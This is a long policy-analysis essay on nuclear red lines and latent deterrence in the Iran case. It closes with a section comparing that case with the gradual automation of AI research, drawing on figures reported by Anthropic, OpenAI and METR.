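A rival can also encourage a defender to wait. In *Defining Our Red Lines* (2012), Michael Singh of the Washington Institute explained that Iran could enrich faster by adding centrifuges, or slow down by turning its uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent into a form unsuitable for further enrichment. In the past, he wrote, Iran had advanced quickly during lulls in negotiations and then returned to talks to relieve the pressure. He also expected it to restrict inspectors in steps that looked modest, so that the United States would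 find it hard to rally other countries. These tactics would give a defender reason to think Iran might soon stop.

Levite and Dalton rely on a handful of examples, and the word "procrastinate" implies that acting sooner would have been better, which is not obvious. By their account, some thirty states explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s, and most states that considered approaching the threshold stopped short or turned back. Several stopped or turned back after the United States offered them protection or threatened to withdraw it. A government that waited while using other kinds of pressure was often making a reasonable bet.

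### The dilution of early 2024

Iran sometimes moved backward, as when it diluted some of its 60 percent uranium between January and March 2024. Eric Brewer, a former director for counterproliferation at the US National Security Council, discusses the episode in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*. American, European and Middle Eastern officials said that Western governments had privately warned Iran about its growing stock and signalled that they were ready to respond more seriously, without saying how. Brewer doesn't say how much the stock shrank, but he calls the reduction minor and too small to affect Iran's breakout time.

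At one point Brewer attributes the dilution to these warnings, but he also suggests other causes. Iran may have wanted to avoid trouble at the IAEA Board's meeting in March. It was also under growing military pressure. Iran-backed militias attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early February 2024. The United States was slow to respond and at first hit mostly low-level targets. After an attack on 28 January killed three American service members, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made its allies there pause their attacks.

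The militia attacks are a clearer case of small steps than the enrichment programme. The United States responded little or not at all to most of them, until one did much more harm than the others. This pattern fits Fearon's reasoning, although American leaders were probably reacting to the deaths rather than to any change in the balance of power.

The dilution is modest evidence that a state advancing by small steps can sometimes reverse. It was small and had several possible causes, and the Western officials who credited the warnings had an interest in believing they worked. Iran's stock also grew again afterwards. But if the warnings contributed, they did so without a public red line or a stated number.

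### Do declared lines help?

In 2012, Israel and the United States disagreed about where to draw a red line for Iran, while analysts debated whether to draw one at all. The Israeli analyst Ephraim Asculai argued against drawing one in *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (The American Interest, 2012). Over the previous decade, governments had announced "points of no return", "technological thresholds" and a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran's underground plant at Fordow would be safe from attack. Iran had crossed most of these lines, and nobody had acted to stop its next advance. Asculai argued that replacing old lines with new ones made governments look less serious to both Iran and the Gulf states.

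Asculai also thought that rigid lines could trap the governments that drew them. Breakout could be defined as enrichment above 20 percent, and in 2012 inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched to as much as 27 percent. If these had come from a real breakout, the United States would have had to decide, while inspectors were still investigating, whether to act. He expected any attack to follow from leaders' overall sense of the situation rather than from the crossing of a particular line. The 2025 strikes largely support his view, since they did not come right after Iran passed a new enrichment limit.

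That October, Singh argued for declared red lines in a newspaper column, *A Red Line Iran Would Take Seriously* (2012). He wrote that their purpose was to make each side's behaviour more predictable, which would help diplomacy and prevent avoidable conflicts, and that they were not automatic triggers for war. He thought President Obama was sending mixed messages by asking Israel for patience while warning Iran that time was limited, and that neither country seemed to believe him. According to the Washington Post's *Puzzled By a 'Red Line' Demand* (2012), however, Obama believed he had been as clear as a superpower should be, because some ambiguity helps to deter an adversary.

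Singh wanted several red lines, on Iran's stockpile, enrichment level, centrifuges, cooperation with inspectors and secret sites. He warned that a single line on uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent would let Iran make small batches of more highly enriched uranium without first accumulating a bomb's worth at the lower level. An Iranian legislator had already talked about enriching uranium to 60 percent for submarines.

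Asculai and Singh disagreed less than their titles suggest. In *Can a Red Line be Drawn on Iran?*, Asculai (2012) wrote that a workable red line had to rest on something measurable, leave time for preventive action, threaten serious consequences and be known to the other side. He preferred a deadline by which Iran would have to suspend work at Fordow, stop enriching to 20 percent and send its 20 percent uranium abroad, or face military action. Singh said that red lines had to be credible and enforceable, and in an essay for The Washington Institute he warned the US government against redefining its own.

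They disagreed mainly about whether the United States would enforce a line once it had drawn one. Asculai doubted that it would, and thought even his deadline was probably unworkable before that year's American election. A deadline has one advantage over an enrichment limit, because Iran could not creep towards a date in small steps. But the governments that set the deadline could erode it themselves by repeatedly extending it by a few weeks.

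The 2015 agreement partly supports Singh's view, because its precise limits let both sides know what to expect, though Iran observed them in return for sanctions relief.

### Three kinds of erosion

Asculai links three changes that people often group together as the erosion of a red line, though each can happen without the others. The rival moves closer to the line or past it, the defender redraws the line, and observers stop believing the threat.

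A rival can advance a long way without breaking a new limit. Iran was already defying the Security Council's ban on enrichment when it installed thousands of centrifuges, so adding them broke no new limit.

A defender who redraws a line can make it looser or stricter. The six powers loosened theirs when they replaced the demand for zero enrichment with a limit of 3.67 percent, and Iran's compliance improved. In 2019 the Trump administration tightened its line. Previously, the line had been Iran having a weapon or the ability to make one quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy*, the administration was extending it to any departure from the limits in the 2015 deal. Iran exceeded those limits in July, and the United States responded with sanctions. A stricter line can damage credibility more than a looser one if the government does not enforce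 it.

Loss of belief is the hardest to observe. The case against using gradual thresholds for deterrence depends on such a loss, because a threat can still deter a rival that has passed several earlier limits. The evidence from Iran is mixed. Brewer thinks Iranian officials took American restraint in the winter of 2023 to 2024 as a sign that their strategy was working. Yet during those months Iran diluted some of its most enriched uranium and kept its declared enrichment at 60 percent. Its leaders may have stopped fearing a response to each small advance while still expecting one if they tried to build a bomb.

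## Did nearness to a bomb protect Iran or invite attack?

Iran hoped to gain some of the safety of having a bomb by staying just short of building one. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, quotes Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former Iranian president, who predicted in 2005 that once Iran could make its own nuclear fuel, its neighbours would see that attacking it "would be foolhardy". But Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025.

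Political scientists call this strategy latent deterrence, and they were debating whether it works long before the strikes. If it does, a state becomes safer as it nears the threshold, and other governments will struggle to enforce a red line there. Otherwise, the state may provoke the attack it hoped to prevent.

### How an unbuilt weapon could deter

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, has developed the fullest theory of latent deterrence. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), he distinguishes three ways it might work.

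| Mechanism | What the state threatens | When the punishment would come | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | To build nuclear weapons | After a delay | The attacker must believe the state would otherwise not build them |
| Delayed attack | To build a weapon and use it | After a delay | The attacker may win, or destroy the programme, first |
| Doubt | To use a weapon it might already have | Possibly at once | The suspicion may itself provoke an attack |

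Yugoslavia made a threat of this kind in 1977, when a general warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Iraq's experience shows that doubt about whether a state has a bomb can worry an attacker, but also that the state may not be able to build one in time. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have a bomb. It didn't. It had started a crash programme the previous August and hoped to have a weapon by April, but the ground war was over by the end of February.

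Delay also makes the punishment less daunting, because leaders give less weight to future harm and may have left office before the other country has a bomb. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it, which would face sanctions and isolation. And a rival that fears the bomb may attack before it is built. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

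Fuhrmann thinks three conditions improve the odds of success. The state needs a known ability to enrich uranium or to reprocess used reactor fuel for its plutonium, which shortens the delay. The stakes must be high enough for others to believe that it would accept the costs of building a bomb. It should also show restraint, by convincing others that it will not build one unless attacked. Restraint is essential to deterrence by proliferation, as a simple model of the attacker's choice shows. The threat to build a weapon deters an attack only when:

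(p₁ − p₀) × C > B

Here p₁ is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the target will get a bomb if attacked, and p₀ is its estimate of the chance if the target is left alone. C is the harm the attacker would suffer if the target got a bomb. B is everything else the attacker would gain from the attack, minus its losses from the fighting.

Suppose C is 100 and B is 5. If the attacker puts the chance of a bomb at 10 percent without an attack and 30 percent after one, attacking adds 20 units of expected harm for a gain of 5, so the attacker holds back. Now suppose it thinks bombing would reduce the chance from 50 percent to 30 percent. Attacking then removes 20 units of expected harm, and is worth doing even if the other harms of fighting exceed the gains by up to 20. In this second case, the target's ability to build a bomb is a reason to attack. Schelling made the general point in the 1960s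 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the promise "And if you stop I won't."

### What earlier research found

Much of the early debate concerned disarmament. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that an aggressor would still expect nuclear retaliation. Michael Mazarr later defended such "virtual nuclear arsenals" as a way to make nuclear war less likely. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz called them "at best a shaky deterrent". He expected states to race to rearm in a crisis because each would fear that a rival would rearm first.

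This debate concerned a world in which everyone had disarmed, whereas Iran faced two adversaries with nuclear weapons. Tristan Volpe's work is closer to Iran's situation. He finds that a state bargains best when it can produce fissile material but has not gone much further. With less capability, it struggles to make a believable threat to build a bomb, and with more, it struggles to make a believable promise not to build one. Volpe studied attempts to extract concessions, but he suggests that the same tension may affect deterrence.

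Statistical studies also disagree. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, compiled data on enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. They found that 31 countries had developed the capacity to build a bomb and that only 10 of them built one. To test for deterrence, they took pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 and checked whether one had started a military dispute with the other. Countries with latent capabilities were less likely to be targets, though Fuhrmann and Tkach call this evidence preliminary. Their measure treats a country with one small laboratory plant the same as a country with a dozen large ones.

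Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark used a different design, looked only at violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being targeted. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions, and concluded that latency "by itself provides few security benefits".

Both results are hard to interpret because countries with enrichment plants may differ from other countries in ways that also affect their risk of attack. A rich country with strong allies may be more likely to have a plant and less likely to be attacked, even if the plant itself does not deter attacks. A country that expects an attack has more reason to want a plant, which would bias the results the other way. A study that counts countries only once they have a working plant also leaves out attacks on programmes that never got that far, such as Israel's raid on a Syrian site in 2007.

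In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) described an attempt to reduce this bias. He took pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010 and measured how similarly they voted at the United Nations. When one rival gained enrichment or reprocessing capability, he compared the change in the pair's voting with the change in similar pairs in which neither country had gained it. If the country's programme was restrained, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar, an effect that lasted at least six years. If the country was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

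This method controls for fixed differences between the pairs, but not for other changes that happen at the same time. If relations between two rivals are improving for other reasons, the one with the nuclear programme may show more restraint and the two may vote more alike. UN votes are also a very indirect measure of whether a country will decide to bomb another. Fuhrmann reports that restrained programmes also brought fewer international crises, while unrestrained ones carried a significant risk of preventive attack.

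### Iran's confidence and its collapse

Eric Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) tests these ideas on Iran between October 2023 and January 2025. Brewer inferred what Iran's leaders thought from their statements, the timing of their actions, press reports, unclassified American intelligence assessments, and his conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. These sources reveal little about what the leaders said to one another in private, and he offers his account only as a plausible picture.

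He describes a strategy that relied on allied militias across the region, ballistic missiles, and the option of building a bomb. He thinks Iran's leaders saw the nuclear option as an asset from October 2023 until about April 2024. Their allies were attacking Israeli and American targets with few consequences for Iran itself. In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of the nuclear programme, told a television interviewer that Iran did not need nuclear weapons because "we have achieved such deterrence" already.

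On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, killing seven Revolutionary Guards officers. Iran responded with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the Guards officer responsible for protecting the nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine, which rested on a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Brewer reads this as a threat to build a bomb. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site but did not strike the site itself. Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning had worked.

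Events in the rest of the year undermined that conclusion. Israel's war in Gaza broke Hamas as a fighting force. In September Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 missiles at Israel on 1 October and did little damage. On 26 October Israel bombed Iranian missile factories and destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems. In December the Syrian government, Iran's only allied state, fell.

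Brewer argues that Iran's leaders had come to see the programme as a liability. His best evidence is that they threatened less as the danger grew. Before Israel's October attack, one of the few calls to revise Iran's nuclear doctrine came from 39 of the 290 members of parliament. Eslami instead stressed how many steps Iran would have to take to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, Iran had elected a more moderate president that summer, which may partly explain the quieter tone.

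### Three aims, three results

Brewer judges Iran's success separately for each of its three aims. Iran succeeded in limiting diplomatic pressure while the United States held off on censuring it at the IAEA. The United States changed course in June 2024 because Britain, France and Germany were ready to censure Iran without American support, and Washington did not want to split with them.

Iran also wanted to attack its enemies through its allies without suffering serious retaliation. Its nearness to a bomb probably helped restrain the United States at first, though the Biden administration had other reasons to avoid a regional war. That nearness had little effect on Israel, which became far more willing to take risks after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

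Iran's most important aim was to keep Israel from striking strategic targets inside Iran, and Brewer calls this a complete failure. However, Israel reportedly considered bombing the main nuclear sites in October 2024 and chose not to. Brewer attributes that decision mainly to American pressure rather than to Israeli fear of an Iranian bomb. But Washington urged restraint partly because it feared escalation, which he concedes might have included Iran building a weapon. Latency may therefore have protected the nuclear sites indirectly, for as long as Israel needed the approval of a cautious American government.

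Iran's own red lines resembled those drawn against it. One former official put the line at any attack on Iranian soil, others at a threat to the state's existence, and the Guards officer at action, or even threats, against nuclear facilities. Salami tactics also worked against Iran's threat. Israel first hit an air-defence system near a nuclear site, then missile factories and a building that Iran had once used for nuclear weapons research, and finally the enrichment plants. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since the plants were hit, though inspectors can no longer check.

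Brewer believes Iran met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions and should have deterred the attack. The doubtful condition is restraint. In his April 2025 essay, Fuhrmann counted a programme as unrestrained only if leaders had decided to build the bomb, made it a high national priority with broad domestic support and did not intend to turn back. By that definition Iran was still restrained. But he also warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build a bomb, and that this belief weakened Iran's deterrent and encouraged calls for an attack.

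Iran's failure therefore fits the theory if the condition for success is that adversaries perceive restraint. Defining the condition this way makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying that the attacker did not believe in the target's restraint.

The strikes count more clearly against another of Fuhrmann's expectations. He thought working enrichment plants made a nuclear programme a less attractive target, because a country that has them usually has many dispersed sites and bombing them could spread radioactive material. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants anyway. Dispersal did help protect the uranium, much of which was in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

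### What changed before June 2025

Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing work that could help build a bomb. According to Brewer, the work included computer modelling, metallurgy and research on the conventional explosives used in a nuclear device. American officials said it could shrink the gaps in Iran's knowledge, but was not a renewed weapons programme and did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

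Until July 2024, American intelligence assessments regularly stated that Iran was not doing the main work needed to build and test a nuclear device. The agencies then dropped that statement, a change that measuring enrichment would not have revealed. Governments that had relied on the statement could no longer do so, although its removal did not amount to an accusation that Iran was building a weapon.

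In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to make a crude nuclear device, presumably because it would be quicker to build. In January 2025, American intelligence agencies assessed that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, was under growing pressure to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003.

Brewer explains this work as a response to Iran's military losses, but the suspicious research began around March 2024, when by his own account Iran was still confident and Hezbollah was intact. Weakness could explain why Iran continued the research and later looked into a crude device, but the research must have started for some other reason.

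There is substantial evidence that Iran was not yet building a bomb. American and Israeli intelligence agencies agreed that Iran was closing technical gaps but that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon. Even Netanyahu, defending the strikes, gave a loose timetable: "It could be a year. It could be within a few months". Much of the suspected research also had non-nuclear uses. None of this rules out a secret decision, but the public case for the strikes rested on how quickly Iran could have built a weapon if it chose to.

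### Why the strikes came when they did

The strikes look only partly like late enforcement of a limit on enrichment. The targets included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan, and Iran had accumulated enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs. But Iran had been enriching to that level for four years, and Israel also killed scientists and military commanders, which enforcing such a limit would not require. The stockpile still mattered, because warhead research is a far less urgent concern when a country has no material to put in a warhead. Brewer attributes Iran's failure to many nuclear provocations over the years, not to a final one.

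Weaponisation research explains the timing better. Brewer calls it a key factor in Israel's decision, and the attacks on scientists suggest that Israel wanted to destroy knowledge as well as machines. The main problem with this explanation is that intelligence agencies had detected the work more than a year earlier, and Israel had not attacked the enrichment plants in October 2024. Reports of work on a crude device came later and may have mattered more, but little is publicly known about them.

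The third explanation is that Israel took the opportunity to attack while Iran was weak. Hezbollah could no longer retaliate effectively, and Iran's best air defences were gone. Israel also feared that Iran was about to mass-produce ballistic missiles, so the opportunity might not last. Most of this weakness already existed by the end of October 2024, but the American government changed afterwards. President Trump was willing to approve an attack, and Israel could expect that the United States might join in. Brewer thinks this change was probably crucial.

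These explanations overlap, as the inequality above shows. The stockpile and the weapons research raised p₀, the chance that Iran would get a bomb if left alone. The loss of its allies and air defences reduced the expected losses from fighting, which raised B. Good intelligence lowered p₁, because Israel expected to notice and stop a dash for a bomb. Because these changes all made an attack more attractive within about a year, the public record is not enough to establish how much each contributed.

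On balance, enrichment gave Israel a lasting motive to attack, and weaponisation research probably strengthened it, but Iranian weakness and American consent best explain why Israel attacked in June 2025. If Hezbollah had still been strong, or if Washington had objected, Iran might have kept the same stockpile without being attacked. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that a state will eventually carry out a threat tied to an enrichment level.

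### Making it safe to stop

A threat meant to stop a nuclear programme works only if the other side believes that holding back will make it safer, and Iran's threat to build a bomb has the same weakness. Suppose Iran's leaders expected a 40 percent chance of attack if they continued and a 35 percent chance if they stopped. Stopping would reduce the risk by only 5 percentage points, and they would lose the option of a bomb. A more frightening threat would not help much if it raised both figures.

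By 2025 Iran had reason to doubt that restraint would protect it. The United States had left the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying, and the strikes came before any known order to build a bomb. The larger attack of February 2026 aimed, according to Brewer, to overthrow the government, and no nuclear concession can satisfy an adversary with that aim.

Iran's conduct in the two wars is consistent with this. Brewer attributes its measured responses in 2024 and 2025 to fear of a larger war and a belief that its enemies' aims were limited. In 2026, with its survival at stake, Iran struck American bases and energy facilities around the Gulf and exploited its control of the Strait of Hormuz. Until then it had also not rushed to build a bomb. Brewer attributes this partly to fear that Israel and the United States would detect the attempt and stop it.

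Governments could draw opposite lessons from the 2026 war. Levite and Dalton expect that some, including Iran's, might conclude that the threshold is not enough and that they need the weapon itself. Others might decide that the threshold is too dangerous to approach. The first reaction has some precedent. Fuhrmann notes that China pushed hard for a bomb after American pressure in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, and that Iran's own weapons effort began during its war with Iraq. It is too early to tell which lesson will prevail. Renewed interest in nuclear options in Poland and South Korea is weak evidence either way, because those countries mainly fear losing American protection.

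Reassurance has to come from both sides. Levite and Dalton want threshold states to accept more transparency and give credible assurances that they will go no further. In April 2025 Fuhrmann proposed a similar deal for Iran that would let it keep some enrichment under close surveillance. He thought Tehran would probably refuse to give up enrichment permanently. The deal would have left Iran with some latent capability, which many in Washington and Jerusalem opposed. It would also have required Iran to trust an American promise not to attack, seven years after the United States abandoned its previous agreement with Iran.

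## Is the automation of AI research gradual in the same way?

The case against deterring automated AI research assumes that AI systems take over the work gradually. Figures from 2026 mostly support this. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of research work that Claude leads has risen month by month, and Claude does none of the work without people. But that share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, whereas Iran took fifteen years after restarting enrichment to enrich uranium to 60 percent. A steady rise in the share of automated work may also speed up research very unevenly.

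| | Uranium enrichment in Iran | Automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Percentage of uranium-235, and mass | None agreed; companies rate their own work |
| Known end point | About 90 percent, with 25 kg of uranium-235 | None agreed; full autonomy is one candidate |
| Bottleneck material | Enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh | Advanced chips, which have many other uses |
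| Independent inspectors | The IAEA, under a treaty, with near-daily access until June 2025 | Outside evaluators, at a company's invitation |
| Peaceful use | Reactor fuel, but very little above 20 percent | Ordinary commercial use at every level |
| Number of actors | One state | Several companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Pace | Fifteen years to reach 60 percent | Large changes within months |
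| Reversibility | Iran can dilute or export uranium but keeps its know-how | A company can withdraw its AI agents but keeps the models and methods they helped to make |

Chips are also harder to take out of use than uranium. Iran could no longer use the low-enriched uranium it shipped to Russia, but a company that stops using its chips for one purpose can use them for another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra, its most capable model, because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical skill in cyberattack. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the lost computing power went to other models. Iran's conversion of enriched gas to oxide in 2013 had a similar effect.

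### Two companies' measurements

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2026, is the closest thing to an enrichment level. It uses a 0-to-5 scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the top three levels. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, with no human involved, it finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

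Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in March and 26 percent in August, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends. The figures for the four months in between were 3, 12, 14 and 22 percent. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic rated none of it at level 5.

To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

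Anthropic compared these ratings with its employees' own. By Globaia's account, Claude and the employees chose the same level 59 percent of the time and were within one level of each other 97 percent of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore fairly consistent, given how imprecise the scale is. But a one-level error can move a task into or out of the 26 percent, and a government enforcing a limit on "leads" would face many disputes over that boundary.

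OpenAI announced a milestone rather than a percentage. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for an AI that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep an experienced person busy for several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much of OpenAI's research it must do, so outsiders could not use it to check the claim.

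OpenAI's other figures give some idea of what the intern can do. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of research tasks, while Anthropic uses Epoch's scale, so their results cannot be compared directly. Both companies also report their own results, and they train the models, choose the measures and decide what to publish. By contrast, when Iran declared its enrichment level, inspectors could check it by taking a sample.

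### An outside assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a newer and more independent estimate on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

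The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

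METR listed several ways it might have overstated the change. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on tasks a computer can grade may outpace progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a problem for verification, because the details that would let a rival government check how far a company has automated its research might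 also help it catch up. By contrast, IAEA inspectors could report the weight and enrichment level of Iran's uranium without revealing how to build a centrifuge.

Outsiders would also have had trouble detecting the acceleration. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the steeper trend becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help.) METR judged that Anthropic's own August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

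### Where the gains come on each scale

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of research time, does that work instantly, and leaves everything else unchanged. The speed-up is then at most:

S = 1/(1 − a)

Automating half the work of AI research doubles its pace. Automating 80 percent makes research 5 times as fast, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 98 to 99 percent raises the speed-up from 50 to 100 times, a bigger gain than automating the first 98 percent.

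Enrichment has the opposite pattern. About nine-tenths of the work comes before 20 percent, so a country held at that level has only a tenth left. The enrichment scale measures effort already spent and the automation scale measures the resulting pace, but the contrast still matters when deciding where to draw a line. If the formula were right, a company held at 80 percent automation would work at a twentieth of the pace it could reach at 99 percent, so even a line fairly late in the process would prevent most of the acceleration.

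But that line would have to be very precise. Research would go 20 times as fast at 95 percent automation and 100 times as fast at 99 percent, and Anthropic's ratings are much too coarse to tell those levels apart.

The formula also depends on strong assumptions, two of which the table relaxes separately. In the third column, AI does its share of the work ten times as fast as people, rather than instantly. In the last column, AI again works instantly, but 30 percent of the original research time is spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, and automation applies only to the other 70 percent.

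| Share of human work automated | Simple formula | AI ten times as fast as people | 30% of time spent waiting for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 100% | No limit | 10 times | 3.3 times |

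If the wait for computers is fixed, automating the last few percent of the work adds little to the speed-up. Checking AI's work limits the speed-up in a similar way. If AI took over 80 percent of the work but people spent 15 percent of the original time reviewing the results, the speed-up would be 2.9 times instead of 5.

Other assumptions could make the formula's estimate too low. It assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster. With cheap agents, they might run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, or switch to methods that rely more on what AI does well. The formula also treats *a* as fixed, although faster research may produce models that can take over more of the work.

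### Eighty percent of the code

The simple formula helps explain how AI can do a large share of the work while overall gains stay modest. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that by the second quarter the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet in late September, according to thezvi, Anthropic estimated its overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

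Writing code is only part of research. If it takes 30 percent of researchers' time and AI removes 80 percent of that, researchers save 24 percent of their time and research goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, research would go only 1.4 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit because people could not review the code as fast as Claude wrote it.

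The size of a speed-up gives a rough idea of how much human time AI has saved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simple formula, that corresponds to automating 41 percent of the work. Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which corresponds to 92 percent. METR treated those answers, from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

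Estimates differ on how much more productive research staff would have to be to double the pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was seeing. Taking the fourfold gain in the title, that would be about a 40-fold gain. The essay itself guesses fivefold, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. METR's doubling came when employees were claiming a 12-fold gain, which is closer to the essay's figures than to Anthropic's. But the 12-fold figure is unreliable, and METR did not attribute the whole doubling to AI.

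### A sharp change or more bottlenecks

A sharp change is most likely if the last human tasks are delaying everything else and AI learns to do them all at about the same time. Epoch AI's ratings suggest which tasks these are. According to Globaia, AI already leads on writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, but people still choose what to work on, decide what to release and allocate computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. One model with good research judgement could take over much of the remaining human work at once.

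The change could be sharper still if each gain speeds up the next. On 10 November, six AI Futures Project forecasters put METR's findings into their model. All six now expect an AI in 2027 that can do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. With feedback included, their model produces four to five years of progress in 2027, measured at the pace of 2024 to mid-2025. They call the analysis highly preliminary. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given less than a 4 percent chance of progress being this fast by now. That error may justify taking the acceleration seriously, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on the new forecast.

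The same data also fit a one-time jump. If the pace stays where it is, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress. METR's report can't show which account is right. Globaia also notes that if one large training run produced the jump and the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, superintelligence would come around 2030 rather than in 2027.

People who expect bottlenecks to continue can point to Anthropic, where review became the constraint as coding got faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says computing power may matter more as other constraints ease. But automation can also remove bottlenecks. OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments. As agents took over the troubleshooting, attendance fell and one team ended its office hours.

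METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. The evidence so far suggests that constraints move from one part of research to another while overall progress speeds up. That pattern is consistent with gradual automation, but also with the early stage of a process that later becomes abrupt.

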